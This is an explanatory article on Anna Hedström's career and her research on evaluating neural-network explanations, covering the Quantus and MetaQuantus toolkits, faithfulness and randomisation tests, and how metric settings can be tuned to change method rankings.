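# Anna Hedström: career and research on evaluating explanations of neural networks

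## Education, the Berlin research groups and the problem of judging explanations

Anna Hedström is a machine-learning researcher who studies explanations of neural networks, especially how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. During her doctorate at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), she led the development of Quantus, an open-source toolkit for scoring explanations. She has since moved on to language models and, as of 2026, is a postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zürich.

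A neural network learns a task from examples by adjusting its parameters, a large set of internal numbers. Nobody writes down the rules it learns, and they can't be found by reading the parameters. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build methods meant to recover why a trained network gave a certain output. The many existing methods often disagree, and there is usually no correct answer to check them against. Hedström's doctoral work was about how to evaluate explanations without one.

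The only available account of her earlier career is a third-party copy of her online profile from 2026, so the details are self-reported and second-hand. According to the profile, she earned a bachelor's degree at University College London (UCL) and a master's at KTH in Stockholm, and worked at the payments company Klarna, the engineering group Bosch, the analytics firm Black Swan Data and the consultancy BCG. It also lists Marina Höhne and Wojciech Samek as her doctoral advisers, which is easy to believe because both co-authored her main first-author papers from 2023 to 2025.

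### The groups in Berlin and Potsdam

Höhne founded the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab (UMI Lab) at TU Berlin in 2020. The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), an AI research centre where she was a junior fellow, recounted its founding in a portrait of her, *Intelligent machines also need control* (2021). Germany's research ministry had called for proposals in 2019 to bring more women into AI research, and Höhne's proposal won two million euros over four years. She advertised three doctoral posts and received twenty applications, all from men. She then posted the jobs on Twitter, where about 70,000 people read the post, and hired two women and one man. By November 2021 the lab had three doctoral researchers and four student assistants, and Hedström had already published under its name.

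Höhne's lab moved from TU Berlin to Potsdam, where in November 2022 she became a professor at the University of Potsdam and head of a department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB). According to ATB's *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*, her group was to follow her, with three doctoral students due from January. Because of this move, Hedström has a staff page at ATB, *Doktorand Anna Hedström* ("Doktorand" is German for doctoral student), which places her in the department Data Science in Bioeconomy. The setting had some influence on her work, as ATB lists a paper on monitoring grassland among her papers on metrics.

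Samek heads the artificial intelligence department at a different institute, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. Sebastian Lapuschkin, who co-authored most of Hedström's papers on evaluation, also works there. Samek is also a professor at TU Berlin and a BIFOLD fellow. BIFOLD's co-director, Klaus-Robert Müller, runs the TU Berlin machine-learning group where Höhne had been a postdoc. Because the same few people hold posts in several places, readers can easily credit Hedström with ties she did not have.

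Her papers show her affiliations more exactly. *NoiseGrad* (2021), by Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, apparently her first paper with the lab, lists her under TU Berlin's machine-learning group and the UMI Lab. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023), by Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, lists her under TU Berlin and the UMI Lab at ATB, and only her co-authors under HHI and BIFOLD. By 2024 she had an HHI affiliation too, which appears in May in *CoSy*, by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), on written descriptions of single neurons, and in October in *quanda*, by Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. None of the four papers gives her a BIFOLD affiliation. BIFOLD's website lists a later paper of hers, *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (2025), by Hedström, Bommer and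 colleagues, but Samek is a co-author, so the listing is weak evidence that she herself had a tie to BIFOLD.

The ministry funded a project called Explaining 4.0, which ran from September 2020 to the end of 2024. Its original aim was to explain networks as a whole, by the concepts they have learned, instead of one prediction at a time. Evaluation was one of six work packages, but its role grew. In Höhne's final report, *Explaining4.0*, from the University of Potsdam and ATB Potsdam, four of the six packages deal with how to judge an explanation without a correct one to compare it with, and evaluation comes first among the project's three lines of research. Höhne singles out five software tools as having set new standards. Hedström is an author of the papers behind all five and the first author of three.

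### Attributions and the missing answer key

Most of these tools deal with attributions, explanations that score each feature of an input by its importance to one prediction. In a photograph, the features are the pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Hedström and colleagues write an explanation method as a function Φ that takes an input *x*, a model *f* and the model's prediction *ŷ*, and returns a list *ê* of scores, one for each feature of *x*.

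The simplest attribution is the gradient, also called saliency, which scores a pixel by how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. In 2015, researchers at HHI and TU Berlin, with collaborators from the University of Oslo, introduced another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backward through the network from the model's output to the pixels, giving higher scores to the neurons that contributed more.

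A well-known case, which Fraunhofer HHI retells in *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, shows why people want such a heatmap. An image classifier was good at recognising pictures of horses, but it had learned to do so from a copyright watermark on many of them.

The same case shows why looking at heatmaps is a poor way to judge them. Suppose two methods explain the horse classifier, and one marks the horse while the other marks the watermark. Most people would prefer the first heatmap because it matches their own reasons for calling the picture a horse, but it would be wrong because the classifier relies on the watermark.

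Researchers can count an ordinary image classifier's errors by comparing its answers with the labels people have given the test pictures. To count an explanation method's errors in the same way, they would need the correct explanation of each prediction, known as the ground truth. Nobody has this, because it would require already understanding how the network reached its answer, and then the explanation method would be unnecessary.

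One way around this is to build data for which the right explanation is at least partly known. For the NoiseGrad paper, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto randomly chosen photographs, using the same mix of backgrounds for every digit so that the background carried no information about the right answer. A good heatmap should therefore highlight the digit. They published no scores for how well heatmaps did this on ordinary photographs, because they could not guarantee that the model ignored the background in those.

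This helps, but it does not supply full ground truth. The outline of the digit marks where the useful evidence is, not necessarily what the network used, and a network can react to things that are of no use to it. Hedström and colleagues note in a footnote that even purpose-built labels may not match how the model decides, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true labels.

So researchers fall back on proxies, meaning properties that a good explanation ought to have and that they can measure. NoiseGrad is a fair example of how far these get one. The method is meant to improve on the gradient, whose heatmaps tend to be grainy. An earlier technique, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting explanations. NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and disturbs the model: it multiplies each of the network's weights by a random number close to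 1, computes the explanation for the altered network, repeats this about ten times and takes the average,

$$E_{NG}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} E\big(x, f(\cdot, W_i)\big),$$

where the *W<sub>i</sub>* are the *M* disturbed sets of weights. The recommended amount of noise is whatever costs the model about 5% of its accuracy above chance. A combined version, FusionGrad, disturbs input and weights together.

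Bykov and colleagues used the pasted digits to compare NoiseGrad and FusionGrad with the plain gradient on four properties. On localisation, the share of the highest scores that fall on the digit, the gradient got 0.73, NoiseGrad 0.83 and FusionGrad 0.84. Both new methods were also much steadier under small changes to the input. On faithfulness the three scored 0.34, 0.36 and 0.37, a small gain next to a spread of about 0.15 around each average. The plain gradient scored highest on sparseness, which rewards a heatmap for concentrating on few pixels, with 0.63 against 0.58 and 0.57. Whether the new methods are better depends on which properties one thinks matter, and also on whether each metric measures the property it is named after, which the experiment could not check.

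### Faithfulness and pixel-flipping

Of these properties, faithfulness is closest to what people mean by a correct explanation. It is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and much of Hedström's later work is about it. In their 2025 paper, Hedström and colleagues write that how to determine faithfulness without ground truth is a universal question for the field.

Researchers can test an explanation by running the model again on a changed input. If the explanation gives a feature a high score, changing that feature should change the output a lot. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022) describe all faithfulness tests as perturbing features and comparing the effect on the prediction with the explanation's scores for those features.

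Pixel-flipping, from 2015, is one of the oldest and simplest members of this family. The tester removes features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the output after each removal. An example small enough to do by hand is a model with three inputs,

$$f = 3a + b + 0c,$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1, so that the output is 4. "Removing" a feature means setting it to zero. Explanation A ranks the features *a*, *b*, *c*. Explanation B ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*.

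| Features set to zero | Output under ranking A | Output under ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| the top one | 1 | 4 |
| the top two | 0 | 3 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean output** | **1.25** | **2.75** |

Under ranking A, the output drops sharply at the first removal because that feature contributed most. Under ranking B, the first removal changes nothing because *c* has no influence on the model. A faster drop gives a lower mean, which indicates a more faithful ranking. Of the six possible orders, A has the lowest mean and B the highest.

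Because the formula is known here, anyone can confirm that the metric's result is correct. The metric used only the outputs, not the formula, so the same procedure works on a network with millions of parameters that nobody can read. Its weakness is that it uses only the order of the scores. An explanation that scored the three features 3, 1 and 0 would do exactly as well as one that scored them 100, 2 and 1.

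Setting values to zero causes the more serious problem. Zero is an ordinary number in the formula, but blanking out scattered pixels in a photograph produces an image unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output may then fall because the image is strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered, and the tester cannot tell which caused the drop.

One could replace the pixels with something other than zero, such as the image's average colour, random noise or shuffled pieces of the picture. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried a range of these replacements on a standard image classifier, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images. They used the Deletion metric, which works like pixel-flipping. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that somebody could pick one to make a favoured method win.

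They also proved that this happens with linear models, where strangeness is not the issue. The three-input formula is enough to see why. Keep it as it is, but let *b* equal 5, so that the output is 8. Setting *b* to zero now costs 5 and setting *a* to zero costs only 3, so a tester who uses zeros will favour explanations that put *b* first. A tester who adds a little random noise to each feature will find that the output moves three times as far for *a* as for *b*, because the slope is 3 for one and 1 for the other, and will favour explanations that put *a* first. Neither tester has made a mistake. They mean different things by "important", and the choice of replacement decided between the two meanings without anyone having to state it. (When all the inputs equal 1, as in the table, the two meanings give the same order, which is why the problem did not show up there.)

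None of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tested on images both removed the information and left a picture that was normal for the network. The ones that removed information well made the pictures strange, while the gentler ones left information behind. Even when the replacement filled the entire image, leaving nothing to recognise, the network in most cases still predicted a class with confidence. Running the procedure in reverse, from an empty image to a full one, gives more stable rankings, but about 80% of that score comes from images far from the training data. They propose generating a replacement image that produces no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This improves the trade-off, but a new replacement has to be generated for each model.

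## Quantus and MetaQuantus, 2022 to 2023

Research groups usually wrote their own tests to score explanations. They prepared images, scaled heatmaps and replaced pixels in different ways, and their results for the same explanation method sometimes contradicted each other. In *Quantus*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) complained that papers often drew conclusions from "one-sided, sometimes methodologically questionable evaluation procedures". To address this, they built a software library, also called Quantus, which collects metrics from many papers and runs them through one interface.

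Hedström wrote the Quantus paper with Leander Weber, Franz Motzkus, Samek and Lapuschkin from HHI, Dilyara Bareeva and Höhne from the UMI Lab, and Daniel Krakowczyk from the University of Potsdam. They posted it in February 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2023. Quantus is a free and open-source library that works with PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common frameworks for building neural networks.

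To use Quantus, someone supplies a trained model, a batch of inputs with their labels, and the attributions to evaluate, then picks and configures a metric. The paper's example runs pixel-flipping, painting removed pixels black and ignoring whether an attribution score is positive or negative. One more line of code runs the test and returns the scores. Robustness metrics also need the explanation method itself, because they have to explain altered copies of the input. Users can also run many metrics on many explanation methods at once and get a table of averages. In these runs, Quantus treats each configuration of a metric as a separate metric, which is sensible given how much the settings matter.

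### The six categories

Hedström and her co-authors sorted the metrics into six groups.

| Category | What it tests | Metrics in the 2023 paper | Metrics in release 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high scores affect the model's output more | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not | 4 | 8 |
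| Localisation | Whether the high scores fall inside a chosen region, such as a box around an object | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation relies on only a few features | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the tester randomises the model's parameters or picks a random class to explain | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a stated mathematical rule | 3 | 3 |
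| **Total** | | **27** | **37** |

One axiomatic rule, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a blank input. For the formula 3*a* + *b* + 0*c*, with every input at 1, the scores 3, 1 and 0 pass because they add up to 4. The scores 100, 2 and 1 fail, although both sets of scores get the same pixel-flipping result.

Some of these categories have little to do with what the model computes. A complexity metric uses only the heatmap, so a single bright dot gets the best score whatever the network does. A localisation metric requires someone to decide in advance where the evidence should be.

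The paper compares Quantus with three other libraries. Captum and AIX360 had two evaluation metrics each, and TorchRay had one. None of the three is mainly for evaluation, so the comparison shows a lack of evaluation tools more than it shows Quantus outperforming competitors. The paper's text gives the number of metrics in Quantus as "30+", but its table lists 27. The current project page gives "35+" and lists 37.

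Hedström and colleagues warn that no single metric suits every task and that results can depend heavily on a metric's settings. They built alerts into the software to make users think about their choices. According to the project page, the metrics' original inventors have not checked the implementations, and a metric may not measure what its inventor claims. The page's example is the use of entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, to represent complexity.

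### Choosing an explanation method for climate maps

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) showed how a scientist might use this work. Hedström co-authored the study, and its final version came out in 2024. The team trained two networks to identify the decade from a world map of one year's average temperatures. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model covering 1920 to 2080. One network was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which takes the map as one long list of numbers, and the other was a convolutional network (CNN), which processes it in patches. The MLP identified the correct decade for 67% of test maps and the CNN for 71%.

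The team compared ten explanation methods, nine of them on the MLP. Four were sensitivity methods, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change at each point: the gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. The other six measure how much each point contributes to the output: input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP and three variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The choice of method clearly affected the explanation. On the map for 2068, DeepSHAP and the variant LRP-z gave some areas opposite signs, meaning that the same area was marked as evidence for the decade under one method and against it under the other.

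Bommer and colleagues took two metrics from each category except the axiomatic one and applied them to 50 randomly drawn explanations. Because the metrics use different scales, they converted each result *q* into a skill score, an idea from weather forecasting:

$$S = \frac{q - q_r}{q^* - q_r},$$

where *q<sub>r</sub>* is the result for a random heatmap and *q*\* is the best possible result. A skill of 0 means no better than random, and 1 means perfect.

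On the MLP, every method scored between 0.85 and 0.93 for robustness, so robustness barely distinguished them. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z were the most faithful, with skill scores of up to about 0.6. The sensitivity methods were less faithful but did better on the test that randomised the network's parameters. All methods did badly on localisation, which the team tested with a box drawn around the North Atlantic. They suspected that the box was in the wrong place or the wrong size.

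Their procedure is to decide which properties matter for the task, compute the skill scores for those properties, and rank the methods. They wanted explanations that were robust, concise, faithful and responsive to the network's parameters, and chose LRP-z for the MLP. LRP-z showed that the network relied heavily on a patch of cooling in the North Atlantic. They also advised running a sensitivity method alongside LRP-z, which was weak on randomisation.

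The faithfulness result follows partly from how faithfulness is defined. The tests mask points and measure how the output changes, which is close to what a contribution method calculates, and Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity methods are bound to look less faithful by this standard. The same split appeared in the three-input formula, where zeros and small noise favoured different explanations. The choice of LRP-z also holds only for this network. On the CNN, the pattern for faithfulness and randomisation was similar, but the results for robustness, complexity and localisation differed.

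### When metrics disagree

In the climate study, one faithfulness metric ranked the sensitivity methods above the random heatmap and the other ranked them below it. The 2023 MetaQuantus paper opens with a starker disagreement. Hedström and colleagues trained a network on the pasted digits from the NoiseGrad experiments and explained its predictions with three methods. The Gradient method ranked first under one faithfulness metric and last under another.

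The two metrics were pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation, which replaces random groups of features and checks whether the drop in output rises and falls with the groups' total scores. The two can disagree even when both work as intended. Suppose the model is the formula 3*a* + *b* + 0*c*, and one explanation scores the features 10, 9 and 0 while another scores them 10, 0 and 1. The first does better on pixel-flipping (a mean output of 1.25 against 1.5, where lower is better) because it ranks the features correctly. The second does better on Faithfulness Correlation with groups of one feature (0.91 against 0.81) because the first makes *b* look almost as important as *a*.

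Hedström and colleagues argue that when metrics disagree, nobody can directly determine which to trust. A metric scores the explanation that a method gives for a model's prediction. Because there is no correct explanation to compare the method's output with, nobody can check either the explanation or its score. They call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

The way around this problem is to separate validity from reliability. A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results under consistent conditions. (Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too high are reliable but not valid.) Checking validity would need the missing ground truth, but checking reliability only needs repeated measurements under controlled changes. Hedström and colleagues wrote that they had "no interest in developing yet another quality estimator", their term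 for a metric, and that the field needed ways to test the ones it had. Even so, Quantus soon included two new metrics by Hedström and others, both versions of the parameter randomisation test and also dated 2023.

### How MetaQuantus scores a metric

MetaQuantus tests metrics for two failure modes. A metric should be resilient to noise, so its scores should barely change after a minor perturbation, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. It should also react to a disruptive perturbation, which changes the predicted class. The tester can perturb either the input or the model. For images, a minor perturbation might add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, and a disruptive one might add noise between 0 and 1. To perturb the model, the tester disturbs the weights as NoiseGrad does, either slightly or heavily.

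The software repeats this several times and computes four numbers, each between 0 and 1.

| | After a minor perturbation | After a disruptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| **Intra-consistency (IAC)**: do the scores move? | The average *p*-value from a test comparing scores before and after; high if they hardly move | One minus that average; high if they move a lot |
| **Inter-consistency (IEC)**: do the rankings behave? | The share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank | The share of cases in which the score gets worse |

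The meta-consistency score is the average of the four. Hedström and colleagues computed it for ten metrics, two from each category except the axiomatic one, on four sets of images. The results below are for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each is an average over the input and model tests.

| Category | Metric | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
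| Faithfulness | Pixel-flipping | 0.698 | 0.626 |
| | Faithfulness Correlation | 0.480 | 0.540 |
| Robustness | Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| | Max-Sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| Randomisation | Parameter randomisation test | 0.697 | 0.583 |
| | Random Logit | 0.604 | 0.666 |
| Complexity | Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| | Complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 |
| Localisation | Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.580 | 0.552 |
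| | Pointing-Game | 0.537 | 0.586 |

No metric scored close to 1. Across the four sets, robustness and randomisation metrics did best on average and complexity metrics did worst. The localisation metrics and the complexity metrics each had similar profiles on three network designs. The team also tried twelve configurations of Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet. Replacing 102 pixels at a time with the mean value did best, but the differences were small.

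But the combined score is hard to interpret. When a perturbation has no systematic effect, *p*-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric whose scores only vary at random therefore gets about 0.5 for the first of the four numbers, however small the variation. Of the 20 ImageNet results for that number, 15 fall between 0.45 and 0.6.

Averaging the four numbers also hides failures, so they have to be read separately. To check their framework, Hedström and colleagues built a dummy metric that returned the same scores whatever the model, data or explanation. It got 1 on both resilience numbers and 0 on both reactivity numbers, as it should. Its average was therefore 0.5, slightly above Faithfulness Correlation's average on ImageNet.

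On ImageNet, with three explanation methods to rank, Faithfulness Correlation kept a method's rank after minor noise in about 34% of cases on the input test and 33% on the model test. Chance would give 33%. On MNIST, with six methods, the figure was 19%, against 17% by chance. A ranking based on the metric here would therefore mean very little. Much of the instability may come from the metric itself, which picks groups of pixels at random and, in this experiment, filled them with random values.

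Pointing-Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object, had the opposite problem. When Hedström and colleagues scrambled the network's weights on MNIST, its four numbers were identical to the dummy's. They suspect the cause is the size of the boxes, which covered about 35% of a typical MNIST image and up to 64% of some, so even a bad heatmap can easily have its peak inside one.

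### Reliable but wrong

A metric could pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing. On the pasted digits, where the boxes were smaller, Pointing-Game scored 0.873 on the input test, the highest single result in the benchmark. But the metric still rests on the assumption that the network uses the object. If it were applied to the horse classifier, slight noise would leave the heatmaps and scores unchanged, while heavy noise would scatter the heatmaps and lower the scores. The metric would therefore meet MetaQuantus's requirements while scoring the heatmap that marks the horse above the correct one, which marks the watermark. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that reliability does not imply validity, and call validity an open question.

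MetaQuantus can also penalize a perfect faithfulness metric. Suppose a disruptive perturbation turns 3*a* + *b* + 0*c* into *a* + 0*b* + 3*c*. An explanation method that returns the coefficients gives 3, 1, 0 before and 1, 0, 3 after, and is correct both times. A perfect metric would give it the top score both times, and MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure to react to the perturbation. The framework assumes that explanations get worse when the prediction breaks down, though an appendix to the paper says this may not always hold.

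The resilience half of the framework is easier to justify than the other half because it relies on fewer assumptions. If noise too small to change a prediction changes how a metric ranks explanation methods, the metric can't rank them reliably, whatever it measures.

### Use and criticism since 2025

Quantus is a modest software project but a common reference point in the research literature. It had 634 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2025, and its code had last changed in July, according to *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus*, its entry in Good First Issue, a directory for people looking for open-source work. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of methods for explaining models that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images, uses all six Quantus categories in its section on objective evaluation. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*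 (2026) counts Quantus among the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. It also warns against using faithfulness as the only criterion, because earlier work found faithfulness metrics inconsistent.

Some researchers use Quantus scores to design explanation methods as well as to judge them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) decides which layers of the network a new method should use by testing every option on all the chosen metrics. It tunes the competing methods the same way, which keeps the comparison fair, but any flaw in the metrics then affects both the methods and their scores.

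Researchers who use Quantus still choose different settings. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches instead of scattered pixels, and notes that any way of perturbing an image biases the result. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) presents a fixed Quantus configuration as a way to eliminate such confounders, so that any remaining differences come from the networks. That claim is too strong, because fixing the settings makes results comparable with each other but doesn't stop them from depending on the settings chosen. Picard and colleagues showed that a different replacement value can produce a different ranking.

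Metrics still disagree on how to rank explanation methods. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, compares the rankings that faithfulness metrics produce across all its datasets and models. Some of the metrics agree moderately, but two show no correlation with the others.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such criteria should be expected to disagree. They construct a small model with four inputs, compare three explanations of the same output, and show that a different explanation scores best under each of three published faithfulness criteria. The first criterion tests how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the output, the second whether the top features alone are enough to sustain the output, and the third how far the output falls without them. All three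 are reasonable readings of "accurately represents the model", and the general idea of faithfulness does not determine which to use.

If they are right, part of the disagreement that MetaQuantus was meant to resolve is not measurement error, and no reliability test could remove it. Shanklin and colleagues think the choice has to be based on how the explanation will be used. Their example is American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The form and purpose of that notice justify some choices in a metric and leave others open.

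## Repairing the tests and seeking a general measure, 2023 to 2025

The model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) had more influence than the other metrics in Quantus. Researchers had recommended discarding some explanation methods because of its results. If the test was unsound, they may have rejected good methods along with bad ones. Hedström and her co-authors tried to repair the test, and then turned to problems that affect metrics in general.

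### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If an explanation stays the same when random numbers replace a network's parameters, it can't reveal much about what the network learned. The gradient of the formula 3*a* + *b* + 0*c* is the list of its coefficients, 3, 1 and 0, so changing the coefficients changes the gradient. However, a method that only traced the outlines of objects would give the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one.

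The tester first explains a prediction of the trained network. Then the tester randomises the layer nearest the output and explains the same class again, and continues downward one layer at a time until the whole network is random. At each stage the tester computes

$$q = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l),$$

where *e* is the original explanation, *ê<sub>l</sub>* is the explanation after randomisation down to layer *l*, and *ρ* measures how similar the two are. The faster the similarity falls, the better the method does. (Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained.) The plain gradient did well. Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient by blocking negative signals on the way back through the network, did badly, and Adebayo and colleagues recommended gradient-based methods over methods of that type.

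Critics soon found that methods could fail for other reasons. Integrated Gradients failed in the 2018 experiments, which had dropped the plus and minus signs from the scores, but it passes when the signs are kept. The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed.

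The most damaging objections came from Binder, Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient when the researchers covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They attributed this disagreement between the two tests to two causes.

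One is the similarity measure. A common choice, structural similarity, compares two heatmaps patch by patch and multiplies in the term

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where *σ<sub>AB</sub>* is the covariance of the two patches, *σ<sub>A</sub>*² and *σ<sub>B</sub>*² are their variances and *C* is a constant. Two heatmaps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the term very small when *C* is small. Pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible result. Gradients in many common networks look a lot like noise, so the test favours them.

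The other cause is the order of randomisation. Suppose the lower layers of a network don't respond to the lake in a photograph. The upper layers then can't use the lake, whether they are trained or random, so a correct explanation gives it a score near zero in both cases. When Binder and colleagues kept the first twelve layers of an image classifier and randomised the rest, the lake and the grass in their pictures stayed irrelevant. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In one such network, the outputs before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated. A faithful explanation should then stay similar too, and the test would penalise it for that.

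Several of these critics had helped to invent LRP, one of the methods that score poorly on the test. That is a reason to check their choice of experiments, but the argument about noise is mathematical and holds regardless of who makes it. They objected to using the test to rank methods, but did not dispute that explanations should depend on a model's parameters.

### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber, Lapuschkin and Höhne proposed two new versions of the test in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*. They extended the work in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

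Smooth MPRT tackles the noise. As in SmoothGrad, the tester adds random noise to *N* copies of the input and averages the explanations, and only then compares them:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_{l,i}\right).$$

The randomisation now starts at the bottom of the network, so that no trained layers pass information up to randomised ones. The results stabilise at about 50 copies. On ImageNet, averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods, which counts against them, and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or one LRP variant. Noise had indeed made the gradient-based methods look better than they were. But the largest gap between methods only narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so most of the difference between methods remains.

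Efficient MPRT drops similarity altogether. A fully random network has nothing meaningful to explain, so its explanation should be more disordered than the original. The tester sorts the scores of a heatmap into bins and computes the entropy,

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of scores in bin *i*. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after randomisation of the whole network:

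$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

For example, a heatmap might have eight pixels, with their scores sorted into four bins. If six of the original scores fall in the lowest bin and one in each of two others, the entropy is 1.06 bits. If the scores after randomisation fall evenly, two to a bin, the entropy is 2 bits, and the result is a rise of 88%. This version needs much less computation because it uses only two explanations, one before randomisation and one after.

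Hedström and colleagues tried the new test on ten explanation methods and found no consistent winner. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 verdict. Every method changed at least somewhat with the parameters, so all ten pass if the only requirement is that they depend on the model. A random heatmap, which should come last on a measure of faithfulness, did worse than under the original test but still narrowly beat SmoothGrad or one of the LRP variants in some set-ups.

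They then ran all three versions through MetaQuantus, on two networks for ImageNet and one each for the small pictures of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). Each network had four different sets of explanation methods. The averages of the published reliability scores are:

| Version of the test | Small pictures | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Smooth | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Efficient | 0.67 | 0.62 |

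Each repaired test did better than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. The efficient version's advantage comes entirely from its results on small images.

The efficient test also can't detect when scores move between pixels, as the original could, because entropy depends only on how many scores of each size there are. If randomisation turned 3*a* + *b* + 0*c* into *a* + 0*b* + 3*c*, the gradient would go from 3, 1, 0 to 1, 0, 3. It would have followed the model perfectly, but the efficient test would give it zero, the same as a method that ignored the model. The smooth version removes noise before scoring, but noise is part of the explanation that a user sees, so the test scores a less noisy explanation than the real one, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge.

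No version of the test can show that an explanation is correct. A method could compute the gradient and then assign each score to the next feature along, giving 0, 3, 1 where the right answer is 3, 1, 0. Every score would be on the wrong feature, but the method would depend on the parameters exactly as the gradient does, and the efficient test would give both the same result. The original test would too if the tester measured similarity by rank correlation.

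### Choosing settings to get a result

The repairs add new settings, such as the amount of noise or the number of bins, and a researcher can choose a metric's settings to make a particular method score best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a paper for a workshop at the computer-vision conference ECCV, to see how much it could change the results.

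They chose a test similar to pixel-flipping, because faithfulness metrics need at least three settings, while localisation metrics often have one or none. They varied the number of pixels replaced at each step, the replacement (two kinds of random noise, or a blur) and whether to rescale the scores beforehand. That gives 18 combinations, built from options that are common in the literature. A search through them can look for the settings *a* that give one method its best score, or for those that put a favoured method *m* as far as possible ahead of its rivals:

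$$\max_{a}\ F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a).$$

*F* is the metric, and higher values are better. In the experiments lower scores were better, so the direction is reversed. On MNIST, changing only the replacement changed the ranking of the three methods they compared. One of them, Kernel SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributes by trying many combinations of features.

| Method | Score with uniform noise | Score with blur |
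|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP goes from last place to first. Anyone who published only the right-hand column would be reporting a true result from a standard procedure.

The manipulation did not always work. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to favour each of the three methods on four sets of images, twelve cases in all. In four cases, the favoured method was already first under the default settings. The search put it first in three of the other eight: LRP on MNIST, and saliency and Kernel SHAP on a set of chest X-rays, where any of the three methods could be made to win. On ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, saliency stayed ahead throughout. More than three changes may have been possible, because the search maximised the combined margin over both rivals and could have missed narrow wins.

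They also report that a single method's score can improve by as much as 130%, but the changes in ranking are better evidence than this figure. The score appears to be a sum over the steps of the test, and replacing twice as many pixels at a time halves the number of steps. In two of the MNIST searches, the scores of all three methods roughly doubled or roughly halved together, without changing the ranking.

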